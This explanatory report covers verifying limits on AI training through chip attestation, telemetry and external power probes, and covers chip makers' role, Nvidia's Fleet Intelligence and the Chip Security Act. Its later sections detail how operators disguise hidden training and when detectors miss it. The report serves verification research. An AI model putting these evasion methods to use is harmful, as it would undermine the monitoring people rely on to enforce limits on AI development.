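# Independent external monitoring of AI chips and dependence on chip makers

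## External monitoring and three kinds of dependence on a chip maker

External monitoring of AI chips is a proposed way of checking what a data centre does with its processors. Inspectors would attach their own devices, such as current probes around power cables, meters on the building's electricity supply and taps on network cables, and compare the readings with the work that the data centre's owner says it ran. The proposal comes from research on how governments could enforce limits on AI development, whether at home or under a treaty. The alternative is to use reports generated by the chips themselves, but these pass through circuits, software and cryptographic keys that the chip's maker supplies. Part of the appeal of separate devices is therefore that inspectors might no longer have to trust the maker. Whether they could stop doing so depends on what else they need from the maker besides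 honest reports.

### A data centre that claims to run only inference

Suppose that two rival states agree to stop training AI models above a certain size but can still use the models they already have. One of them hosts a data centre with ten thousand AI chips. The company that runs the chips, the operator, declares that it uses them only for inference, which means answering customers' requests with a finished model. The *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that presses for international limits on AI, includes the same claim, "I'm only using these chips for inference." The other state sends an inspectorate, the verifier, to check. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, so the verifier can't confirm the operator's claim by counting racks.

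Much of the literature calls the operator the Prover, because it has to prove its compliance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that the operator would gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Open refusal to cooperate is less of a worry, since it would count as a sign of guilt. The operator's model, code and customer data are worth stealing, and no operator will let a rival's inspectors read them freely, so the verifier has to rely on evidence that reveals less than the work itself.

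An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplication and addition, on many numbers at once. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and using it means repeatedly multiplying incoming data by them. The largest models do not fit into the memory of one chip, so engineers split the weights across hundreds or thousands of chips joined by fast links. The same hardware can also run a climate simulation, and an observer cannot tell which job a rack is doing by looking at it from the outside.

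A chip's power draw might show whether it is being used for training or inference. A training step has a forward pass, in which the model produces an output, a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that inference has only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimiser update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power dips during it. Large training runs also have a slower power cycle, because all the chips have to pool their results before they can start the next step. Power is high while they compute and lower while they communicate, and the cycle repeats about once a second. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026),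 in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, inference should have no such cycle, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times and the mix on each chip changes at every step. However, they simulated inference rather than measuring it, and other loads with a similar cycle would look like training to a power meter.

Firmware is manufacturer-supplied software that starts a device and controls its basic functions, underneath the operating system and the user's programs. On an AI chip, it can interrupt a calculation, read the chip's memory and pass on sensor readings. Many chips also have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only if their system software carries a signature approved, normally, by the company that sells the chip. That company therefore has considerable control over what the chip can do and what it reports. Shavit notes that Nvidia once used firmware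 to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

### Four things to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research institute RAND, divides the verifier's job into four tasks. A verifier who completes all four can conclude that the operator has not broken the rules on a large scale, meaning with thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

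| Task | In the case of the inference data centre | What separate devices contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work is described truly | The chips really answered the listed requests with the listed model | Network taps, together with re-running samples of the work on chips the verifier relies on |
| Declared work obeys the rules | The agreement permits the model that customers are using | Little; someone has to test the model itself on secured computers |
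| Known data centres do nothing else | Nobody trains a model in the spare hours or on the spare chips | Current probes, power meters and taps |
| No data centres are hidden | The operator has no second site | Nothing; inspectors have to keep track of the chips |

External monitoring is therefore mainly a way to check that declarations are true and that known data centres do no undeclared work. It is useless for hidden sites, because a verifier cannot clamp a probe on a cable it does not know about. Baker and colleagues propose to deal with hidden sites by tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They group this with the "off-chip" methods, but only loosely, because the devices involved are mostly cameras.

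The gap matters because an operator that wants to cheat will pick the task at which the verifier is worst. The chance of catching it is then roughly the chance of detection at that task, however well the verifier performs the others. For example, perfect monitoring of ten thousand chips would not reveal ten thousand more in another province. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the report behind MIRI's summary, recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. Its reasons are that many small sites can now train one model together, that covert sites may be hard to detect and that the chip supply chain is narrow. But tracking chips from the factory would in practice depend on the records of the chip maker and its foundry, which no probe in a data centre can replace.

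### Truth, design information and supply

A verifier depends on the maker for the *truth of the evidence* when a dishonest or careless maker could make the evidence false. Utilisation figures from the chip's firmware are one example.

External monitoring depends on the chip maker for *design information* when the evidence is sound but the verifier cannot interpret it without facts that the maker holds. For example, the verifier may need to know how much power a chip should use for a given calculation, or how two neighbouring chips encode the data they exchange.

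External monitoring depends on the chip maker for *supply, access and maintenance* when it cannot continue unless the maker does something such as selling a batch of chips for comparison, providing a connector that a tap can fit, or fixing a security flaw.

A verifier can have one of these kinds of dependence without the others. Suppose the verifier in our case begins by reading the chips' own counters for power and utilisation, known as telemetry. At this stage it has all three kinds, because it has to trust the firmware's readings, needs the maker to explain what each counter measures, and relies on the maker to keep the counters working from one software version to the next.

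Now the inspectors put their own current probe around the cables that feed each chip. The probe measures the current directly, so falsifying the firmware's counters would not change the reading. A maker could in principle still design a chip whose power consumption disguises its work, but changing how a chip behaves is much harder than changing a reported number. The probe therefore removes most of the verifier's dependence on the maker for truthful data. But it only records a fluctuating current, and to interpret the recording, the verifier still has to know what inference on this chip should look like.

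Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to find out. The verifier can run permitted and forbidden work on its own chips and train a classifier to tell them apart, which requires getting the maker's chips. Or it can get temporary access to the operator's chips and record what permitted work looks like there. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the second approach on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. This method needs neither examples of forbidden work nor design data from the maker, but the operator can interfere with the recording. When Kimpson added training to the reference data, the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on permitted work. The method thus replaces dependence on the maker with exposure to the operator being checked, which will be worse in some cases.

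A verifier using a network tap still depends on the chip maker for supply and access, but the data the tap copies do not depend on what the chip reports about itself. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all the traffic between chips would require changes to hardware that is proprietary or sits in the same package as the chip. A verifier that wants complete coverage will therefore probably need the maker's help.

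Conversely, a verifier might own a warehouse of the maker's chips and a full set of design documents, and so need no further supply or information from the maker. But if its only evidence is attestation, a statement that the chip signs with keys the maker vouches for, it still depends entirely on the maker for truth.

### Distrust of the operator and distrust of the maker

Distrust of a chip's operator is a different problem from distrust of its maker, although a separate device can help with both. Gargiulo and Kulp object to telemetry because software under the operator's control reads the counters, so the operator could invent the values or replay a recording of authorised work while something else runs. This objection concerns the operator rather than the chip maker, and an honest maker could fix the problem by protecting the readings in hardware.

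In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detect training from the chip's built-in counters. They consider two kinds of cheat, a cloud customer who rents chips and controls only its own programs, and an operator that owns the hardware and controls all the software. Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs a mechanism in the chip to work against the operator, one that stops anyone from disabling the counters, altering their values or feeding in false ones. The verifier can then trust the operator less because it trusts the chip's design more, so the mechanism does not help if the chip maker is also suspect.

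Governments already take both positions, sometimes about the same company. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said in late November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its own tool for verifying which chips a provider has and where they are. The tool supports audits by the US Commerce Department. The requirement is meant to stop smuggling, so the suspects are the operators and their customers, and Nvidia supplies the evidence.

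China's internet regulator had taken the opposite view a year earlier. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that on 31 July 2025 the regulator called Nvidia in to explain alleged security risks in a chip that the company sold to Chinese customers. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who, it said, had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Nvidia denied having built any such backdoor and called the idea "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The Chinese complaint concerned hidden control over chips rather than false evidence from them, but a regulator that suspects a chip maker of hiding such controls is unlikely to accept evidence that the maker has signed.

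Under a treaty between the United States and China, with Nvidia chips in both countries, the two sides' inspectors would need different evidence. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would worry mainly about the operator, and might accept evidence that Nvidia vouched for. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have reason to distrust both the operator and the maker. In the worst case, which Shavit raised in a footnote, the two might collude to produce firmware with a backdoor that turns off the logging. Inspecting the chips may not resolve the inspectors' distrust either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

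### From firmware logs to separate devices

Shavit's 2023 proposal put the monitoring inside the chip. The firmware would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory to storage, and keep a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the copy. The operator would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the recorded runs could have produced the fingerprinted weights. Chip makers would sign only firmware that did this logging.

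Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 chips, each saving a snapshot about every ten days, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a month of its end. The inspections guard against tampering by the operator, but the maker's part in the scheme rests largely on trust.

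Proposals for separate devices became more prominent over the next two years. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart described a secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip and could be fitted to existing hardware. They thought classifying workloads by power draw would probably be difficult against a determined state, but perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six "layers" of verification, two of which were network taps and analogue sensors. Their argument for these devices was partly financial. If the security features of existing chips turned out to be flawed, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, whereas a probe or tap can be added to a chip that nobody trusts. They conceded that many of the devices did not exist yet or had never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

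Experiments against operators who try to hide training appeared in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari's, in June, used on-chip telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp's, in September, used an external current probe, and Kimpson's followed in November. A simulated study of whole-facility power by Kimpson, Baker and Graham came out between June and November. In all four studies the adversary runs the chips, and none tests a chip whose maker has set out to deceive the verifier.

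## What on-chip reporting takes from the chip maker

An AI chip can supply two kinds of evidence about itself. Attestation identifies the chip and the system software it has loaded, while telemetry records how hard the chip is working each second. The verifier relies on the chip maker for the accuracy of both, but an operator can interfere with telemetry far more easily.

### An attested report, step by step

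Nvidia publishes few details of how attestation works on its chips. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process for the H100, a data-centre chip, by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the hardware and comparing them with the company's patents.

The factory burns a secret number, the chip's identity key, into fuses on the silicon. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. The verifier has to take Nvidia's word that neither Nvidia nor the factory kept a copy of the key, and that Nvidia has never certified a key stored outside a chip. Anyone who held such a key could sign convincing reports for a chip that doesn't exist. An operator without one would have to extract a key from the silicon.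 Nvidia does not claim to protect against that, but opening the package to probe the chip would probably destroy it.

When the server starts, the driver (the program through which the operating system controls the chip) sends the firmware to the chip. A small processor on the chip then performs secure boot, which means it checks Nvidia's signature before running the firmware. On some boards, a controller made by another company, Microchip, also checks the first piece of firmware. These checks stop an operator from loading altered firmware, but they do not protect against Nvidia. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer the power to approve firmware from the maker to the verifier. But the verifier would then need to understand the firmware, and most of the code is closed.

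The chip then computes a hash of each important component it has loaded, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. An H100 report has room for 64 of these measurements. The chip mixes its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive the key that signs its reports, so altered firmware would produce a different signing key. The verifier has to assume that the chip measures the code it actually runs. Nvidia also wrote the code that does the measuring, and the part that runs first is fixed in the chip at manufacture.

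To check a report, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate, on which the others depend. Three of the five come from the driver on the operator's server, which the operator could have doctored, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of the root. It also checks through an online service run by Nvidia whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads Nvidia's list of expected hashes and compares them with the report. If Nvidia shipped firmware with a hidden function and put that firmware's hash on the list, the report would pass. An operator can't forge the list, but it can prevent the check by blocking the messages.

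The GPU's report is not enough by itself, because the program that checks it runs on the operator's server, in a part of memory that the server's main processor encrypts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote party therefore checks Nvidia's report together with one from the main processor, in that case Intel's. This means the verifier also has to trust a second maker. In 2025, according to SecurityWeek, researchers with physical access to a server's memory broke the protection of Intel's and AMD's processors, and with it Nvidia's GPU attestation. Intel (2025) replied that its product's protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. This is a serious gap for treaty verification, because the suspected cheat owns the building and can open the servers.

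Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors on the H100 produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents contradict each other. They scanned the chip's control registers in its protected mode and found 1,042 fields that still returned values to the host, most of them with no public documentation of what they do. They also found that the host could see and alter some of the bookkeeping around encrypted commands, which might let it reorder, repeat or drop the commands. They reported their findings to Nvidia. To judge whether any of this matters, a verifier would need design information that only Nvidia has.

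Even a flawless report would not show whether the data centre in our example is training a model. Attestation covers the system software at start-up, and approved system software can run training or other work, so the operator could attest ten thousand genuine chips and then train on all of them.

### Telemetry and the operator's software

Telemetry is more direct evidence of how a chip is being used. A sensor on the card measures power, the firmware collects the reading, and a monitoring program reads it through the driver and a software library that Nvidia supplies. The verifier therefore depends on Nvidia for the reading. It also depends on the operator, which controls the server and could replace the library with one that returns invented numbers. This would require only software, whereas the 2025 attack on attestation required equipment attached to the server's memory.

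Telemetry can reveal a lot about a chip's workload if it is reported honestly. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. The runs took about 117 hours of chip time and included training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, used 30-second stretches of readings to distinguish training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It did not use the operator's code, data or model weights. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and tested the classifier on that model, accuracy was above 99%, which suggests that a verifier might not need a sample of every new chip.

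The classifier also flagged 3.06% of the permitted work as training. If the rate were the same in a data centre with ten thousand chips doing only inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any given moment. The inspectors would have to look for chips that the classifier flagged repeatedly, or raise its threshold and miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. The original version caught training at low utilisation only 11% of the time. After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier always recognised it. A real operator would try something new, so the more useful test was to withhold one family from the classifier's training. It then recognised 95.2% of disguised work on average, excluding cases in which the evader had studied the classifier.

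Accuracy dropped to 42.6% in the hardest of those cases. The evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and diluted this training with large amounts of inference. Such training is slow and small in scale. The classifier caught each disguise that spread training over several chips at least 99.6% of the time, which is more encouraging for a treaty about large training runs. However, the experiments used at most eight chips in one machine, and the evaders used a standard programming framework rather than writing their own low-level code for the chip.

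All of these figures assume that the counters are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari partly checked this by measuring a desktop computer's power use with a smart plug. For ordinary work, changes in the GPU's reported power matched changes at the wall almost one for one. The plug also detected that some disguises made the computer's main processor draw far more power, which the GPU's counters missed. But the test covered only one consumer card with a cooperative owner, and a plug can't check counters such as memory use.

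Gargiulo and Kulp's objection, that the operator's own software reads the counters, therefore still applies. Rahman and Tajdari list three things that would answer it:

- a path from the sensor to the monitoring program that the operator can't alter
- a signature on the readings, made with a key in the hardware and tied to a fresh request so that the operator can't replay old ones
- secure boot for the monitoring program itself.

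The chip maker would have to build, or at least permit, most on-chip reporting, so signed telemetry would be only as trustworthy as the maker's keys and firmware.

### The case for on-chip evidence

The best reason to accept this dependence is that a chip has direct access to the code and data it is processing. A power meter or network tap observes the chip from outside, so the verifier has to infer the rest. Baker and colleagues think this inference is the main opportunity for cheating and that on-chip methods avoid it.

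One proposal is for chips to sign certificates for the work they do. A certificate could confirm, for example, that a chip produced a model from a particular program and dataset, or that a particular model wrote an answer. Secure boot would have to stay on permanently so that the operator couldn't skip the certificate for a forbidden run. A limited version already exists as open-source software, but a complete one would also have to recognise model weights and data that the operator had deliberately scrambled.

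The operator does not have to reveal its secrets to the verifier. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted while a chip uses it, can let two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

On-chip methods could also help with hidden data centres, where probes and taps are useless. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive confirmation, signed by the verifier, that their work complies with the rules. An undeclared data centre using only these chips would soon become too slow to be useful. The verifier would still need to find the chip factories and any older chips without this feature. Because the verifier could also disable another country's computers, Baker and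 colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Flaws that come with the chip

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips will withstand a determined state. The record of similar features is mixed. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Intel counted 55 flaws disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related hardware. The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed recommended putting security functions in a dedicated part of the chip, but Nvidia's GPUs use a processor that also does other work. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products, and Nvidia said it had no programme to pay people for reporting flaws.

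Better practice could fix some of this, but chip makers would still face commercial pressure against the stronger security a verifier wants. The same chip has to do the customer's work and check it, so a stronger security feature may make the product worse by slowing the chip down or delaying its release.

Baker and colleagues think that extensive design disclosure and physical inspection of chips might help a verifier that distrusts the maker, as Chinese inspectors might distrust Nvidia. The operator poses a separate risk because it controls the building and the network, though cameras and tamper-evident seals could make physical interference harder to conceal.

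Some flaws are permanent because a maker can update much of a chip's firmware but can't edit the start-up code in read-only memory or redesign a circuit it has already sold. The $120 billion replacement bill mentioned above covers four million H100s, and one estimate is that Nvidia shipped about that many data-centre GPUs in 2023. Sales have grown since, so a flaw common to several generations could cost much more. The replacements would also have to come from a chip maker, quite possibly the one responsible for the flaw. Baker and colleagues allow that existing features may prove secure enough.

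### Fleet Intelligence and location

Governments are starting to rely on on-chip reports to enforce export controls, though not to check what the chips compute. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the customer's servers that reads the chips' telemetry and sends it to a cloud service operated by Nvidia. For the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also uses attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine. It supports the older Hopper generation without this check, even though Hopper's H100 is capable of attestation.

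Nvidia estimates a chip's location from the time messages take to travel between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs, TRT World reported in December 2025, when the company was still demonstrating the feature privately. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, for example, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower than light, so the true distance is normally well below the limit. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make a distant chip seem near. The Decoder reports that the method is about as accurate as other ways of locating devices over the internet, which is good enough to suggest a country but not an address.

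The timing proves something about a particular chip only if that chip signed the reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration on H100s that used Google's cloud servers to do the timing. A government could also set up its own servers near the main data centres. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that 100 to 500 would be enough, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The verifier can therefore do the timing without Nvidia, but it still needs the key that Nvidia vouches for.

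The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 applies to foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Nvidia had already begun requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the tool if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Use was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive the location of every customer's chips. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which generations of chip the rule covers or what would happen to companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has not specified how audits will verify location.

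CBS News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. But 100,000 is only about 2.5% of the number Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2023 alone. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs objected that anyone with something to hide could decline to install the earlier, voluntary version. Requiring installation solves this for known customers, but a smuggler who already has the chips is unlikely to install the program. Auditors would instead have to notice that chips sold to a company were missing from its fleet, and they would need Nvidia's sales records to do so.

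A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or what for. A provider in Malaysia could keep every chip where it should be and still rent them all to a company that the United States wants to exclude. Fleet Intelligence collects power and utilisation readings similar to those that Rahman and Tajdari used, so Nvidia could in principle look for signs of training in them. But the readings come from a program that the customer installs and manages, so the same objection about forgery applies.

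### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would turn chip tracking from company policy into law. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under the bill's main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to ensure that advanced chips sent abroad carry a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. The original deadline was 180 days. Chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that their chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

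The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so it need not be in the chip, and regular audits at the customer's site would count. An audit would depend less on the chip maker than a signed location report would, since an inspector can count chips without trusting their firmware. Rehman objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which would give a cheat time to move chips before the inspectors arrived, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

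The argument over whether tracking was feasible also depended on chip makers for design information. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Within three weeks, Nvidia was requiring its own tracking tool abroad.

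The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

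### China's questions about backdoors

The same features that reassure US officials have made Chinese officials suspicious. Transformer suggests that the proposed tracking law helped to prompt the Chinese regulator's questions to Nvidia in the summer of 2025. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors or "kill switches". Transformer points out that locating a chip by timing its replies requires neither, and Jacobs reports that the fleet software can't switch a GPU off or change how it behaves. Foreign customers who distrust Nvidia's chips may still buy another company's, whether or not their suspicions are justified.

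Nvidia's offer of transparency answers only part of the Chinese complaint. Customers can read the source code of the fleet monitoring software and decide whether to run it, but the firmware underneath is mostly closed. The regulator suspected that Nvidia might have hidden something in the chip, and customers can't rule that out by reading the monitoring software.

American inspectors could be in the same position. According to Baker and colleagues, the Chinese company Huawei has also built or announced confidential computing for its AI chips. In a data centre that used those chips, the inspectors would check signatures against keys that Huawei vouched for.

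## Telling training from other work by electrical measurement

Inspectors who do not want to rely on keys from Nvidia or Huawei can measure the electricity that the chips use. An operator could alter a telemetry log with software, but to alter the electrical reading it would have to change the work itself, which usually makes the work slower. The sensor shows only how power use changes over time, and it is hard to tell from this whether the chips are training a model. Three studies tried to do so in the autumn of 2026, but none measured a real cluster. Two used a probe on the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, and the third simulated a meter on the supply of a whole data centre.

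### The marks that training leaves

The optimiser update is the easiest of the three phases of a training step to recognise on a single chip, because the current dips during it, which doesn't happen in inference. Gargiulo and Kulp measured how quickly the current fluctuates in each phase and found that almost all the fluctuation is slower than 20,000 cycles a second. The phases differ most below 200 cycles a second, so the verifier doesn't need an especially fast instrument.

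During inference, the chip first reads the customer's whole prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer piece by piece (decode). Prefill is limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, so the two load the chip differently. A detector can easily misclassify prefill as training because prefill is a forward pass over a long stretch of text, much like the start of a training step.

A training run on many chips leaves a second mark, a slower cycle in which power use rises while the chips compute and falls while they pool their results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that chips in real training runs drew close to their full rated power while computing and little more than idle power while communicating. Because thousands of chips pause together, the power use of one data centre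 can swing by tens of megawatts. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for absorbing these swings, a large cluster's power use may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second.

Grid engineers worry about the power swings because a regular oscillation at the wrong frequency can damage a generator. That regularity is also useful to a verifier. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that if an operator splits one training run between several campuses, power use at every campus follows the same rhythm.

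The rhythm depends on communication between chips, so it is barely present in a single chip. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, the repeating cycle changed the chip's power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. A probe on one chip therefore has to detect the optimiser update instead of the rhythm, which is the signal that a meter on the building has to detect.

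### From a current probe to a verdict

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clips around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. Nobody has to cut the cable or install anything on the computer. The coil registers only fluctuations faster than about 34 cycles a second. The verifier can still detect slower events, such as the optimiser update, because the fast fluctuations weaken during these events.

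An oscilloscope connected to a computer read the coil about ten million times a second for five seconds, giving nearly 50 million readings per recording. Software reduced each recording to 30 features. Most describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations, and the rest describe its shape over time, such as how often it repeats and how much of the recording is quiet. None depends on the absolute size of the current, so the verifier does not need the chip maker's figures for how many watts a given calculation should take.

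The features then go to a pair of random forests, the kind of classifier that Rahman and Tajdari used on telemetry. The first separates AI work from other work, and the second separates training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary recordings, covering 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 other kinds of load, such as sorting and copying data. When they tested the classifier on models that were not in its training data, it classified 97% of these recordings correctly. Labelling every recording "training" would have been correct for 55%. When they kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%.

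They then made 680 more recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the training, first when it had learned only from ordinary work and then when it had also learned from the other three disguises. In both cases it had learned from other recordings of the same models. The last column gives the loss of speed compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

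| Disguise | Caught without examples of disguise | Caught after learning from the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing small-scale training with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

An operator that loses 28–69% of its speed needs between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chip-hours to process the same amount of training text. The disguise in the last row also did best against Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier. It changes only a small set of added parameters, so the optimiser update is very short, taking up about 1% of the recording, and barely affects features averaged over five seconds.

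Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches each recording for the update itself. The rule compares the quietest 20 milliseconds with the typical level:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median level)

A steady signal gives a depth near 0. The disguised recordings typically gave about 0.68, meaning the fluctuations briefly fell to about a third of their usual strength. If the dip is deep enough and consists mostly of slow fluctuations, the rule changes the classification from inference to training. The second condition excludes moments when the chip is idle. With this rule, the classifier detected the fourth disguise at least 98% of the time, even though it had never learned from examples of it.

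That 98% is probably optimistic. Gargiulo and Kulp devised the rule after seeing which disguise beat the classifier, so a new disguise might not leave such a dip. They also set the rule's threshold to add no false alarms on their own recordings of permitted work, but it did add some on recordings held out from that calibration. The figure also isn't directly comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, in which the evader had studied the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp describe their disguises as a starting point rather than a full test.

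### Whether a classifier works on someone else's recordings

A verifier would have to train a classifier before the inspection and use it on the operator's chips. Kimpson tried something close to this by training classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applying them to his own. The conditions were favourable because both studies used the same chip model, probe type and hosting company, although the sampling rate and filtering differed.

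The results depended heavily on which recordings the classifier was trained on. The version trained with examples of disguise caught all three test runs in which training ran alongside inference. But it also flagged every stretch of prefill as training, and an honest inference provider does prefill for every customer request. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of prefill, but it completely missed one of the three hidden runs. A verifier could not have told from either classifier which of these errors to expect. The replication itself may explain some of the errors, because Kimpson's version of the method reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings instead of 97%.

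To fit a reliable classifier, the verifier would probably need examples of each chip it monitors running the kinds of work that customers actually run, so it would still have to buy the maker's chips or borrow the operator's.

### Comparing a chip with recordings of its permitted work

Kimpson's alternative is to record the permitted work on the monitored chip and flag anything that looks different. The operator in our example has declared only inference, so the inspectors would record each chip during decode, prefill and idle periods. They would not need to guess how a cheat might disguise training, because training that didn't look like the declared work would be flagged even if it also looked unlike ordinary training.

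The detector is an isolation forest, which learns by repeatedly splitting the reference recordings at random on features like those described above. A new five-second stretch gets a high score if it takes only a few splits to separate from the rest, which means it is unlike the reference. The threshold is the score that 95% of a second set of recordings of permitted work fall below. The monitor scores a new, overlapping five-second stretch every second and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches are above the threshold.

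Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while an H200 ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. On the test day he hid 188 complete episodes of training within declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Kimpson's count of detections includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already sounding. All 188 episodes alternated training with inference. He tested other disguises, including training that ran at the same time as inference, in separate recordings made during development, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches in each group.

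But the margin was small. Permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on the detector's scale, and hidden training between 0.66 and 0.71. None of the disguises was designed to beat this detector, and an operator that knew how it worked might be able to make hidden training score like permitted work. Kimpson also did not test the small-scale training that had caused the most trouble for the two classifiers.

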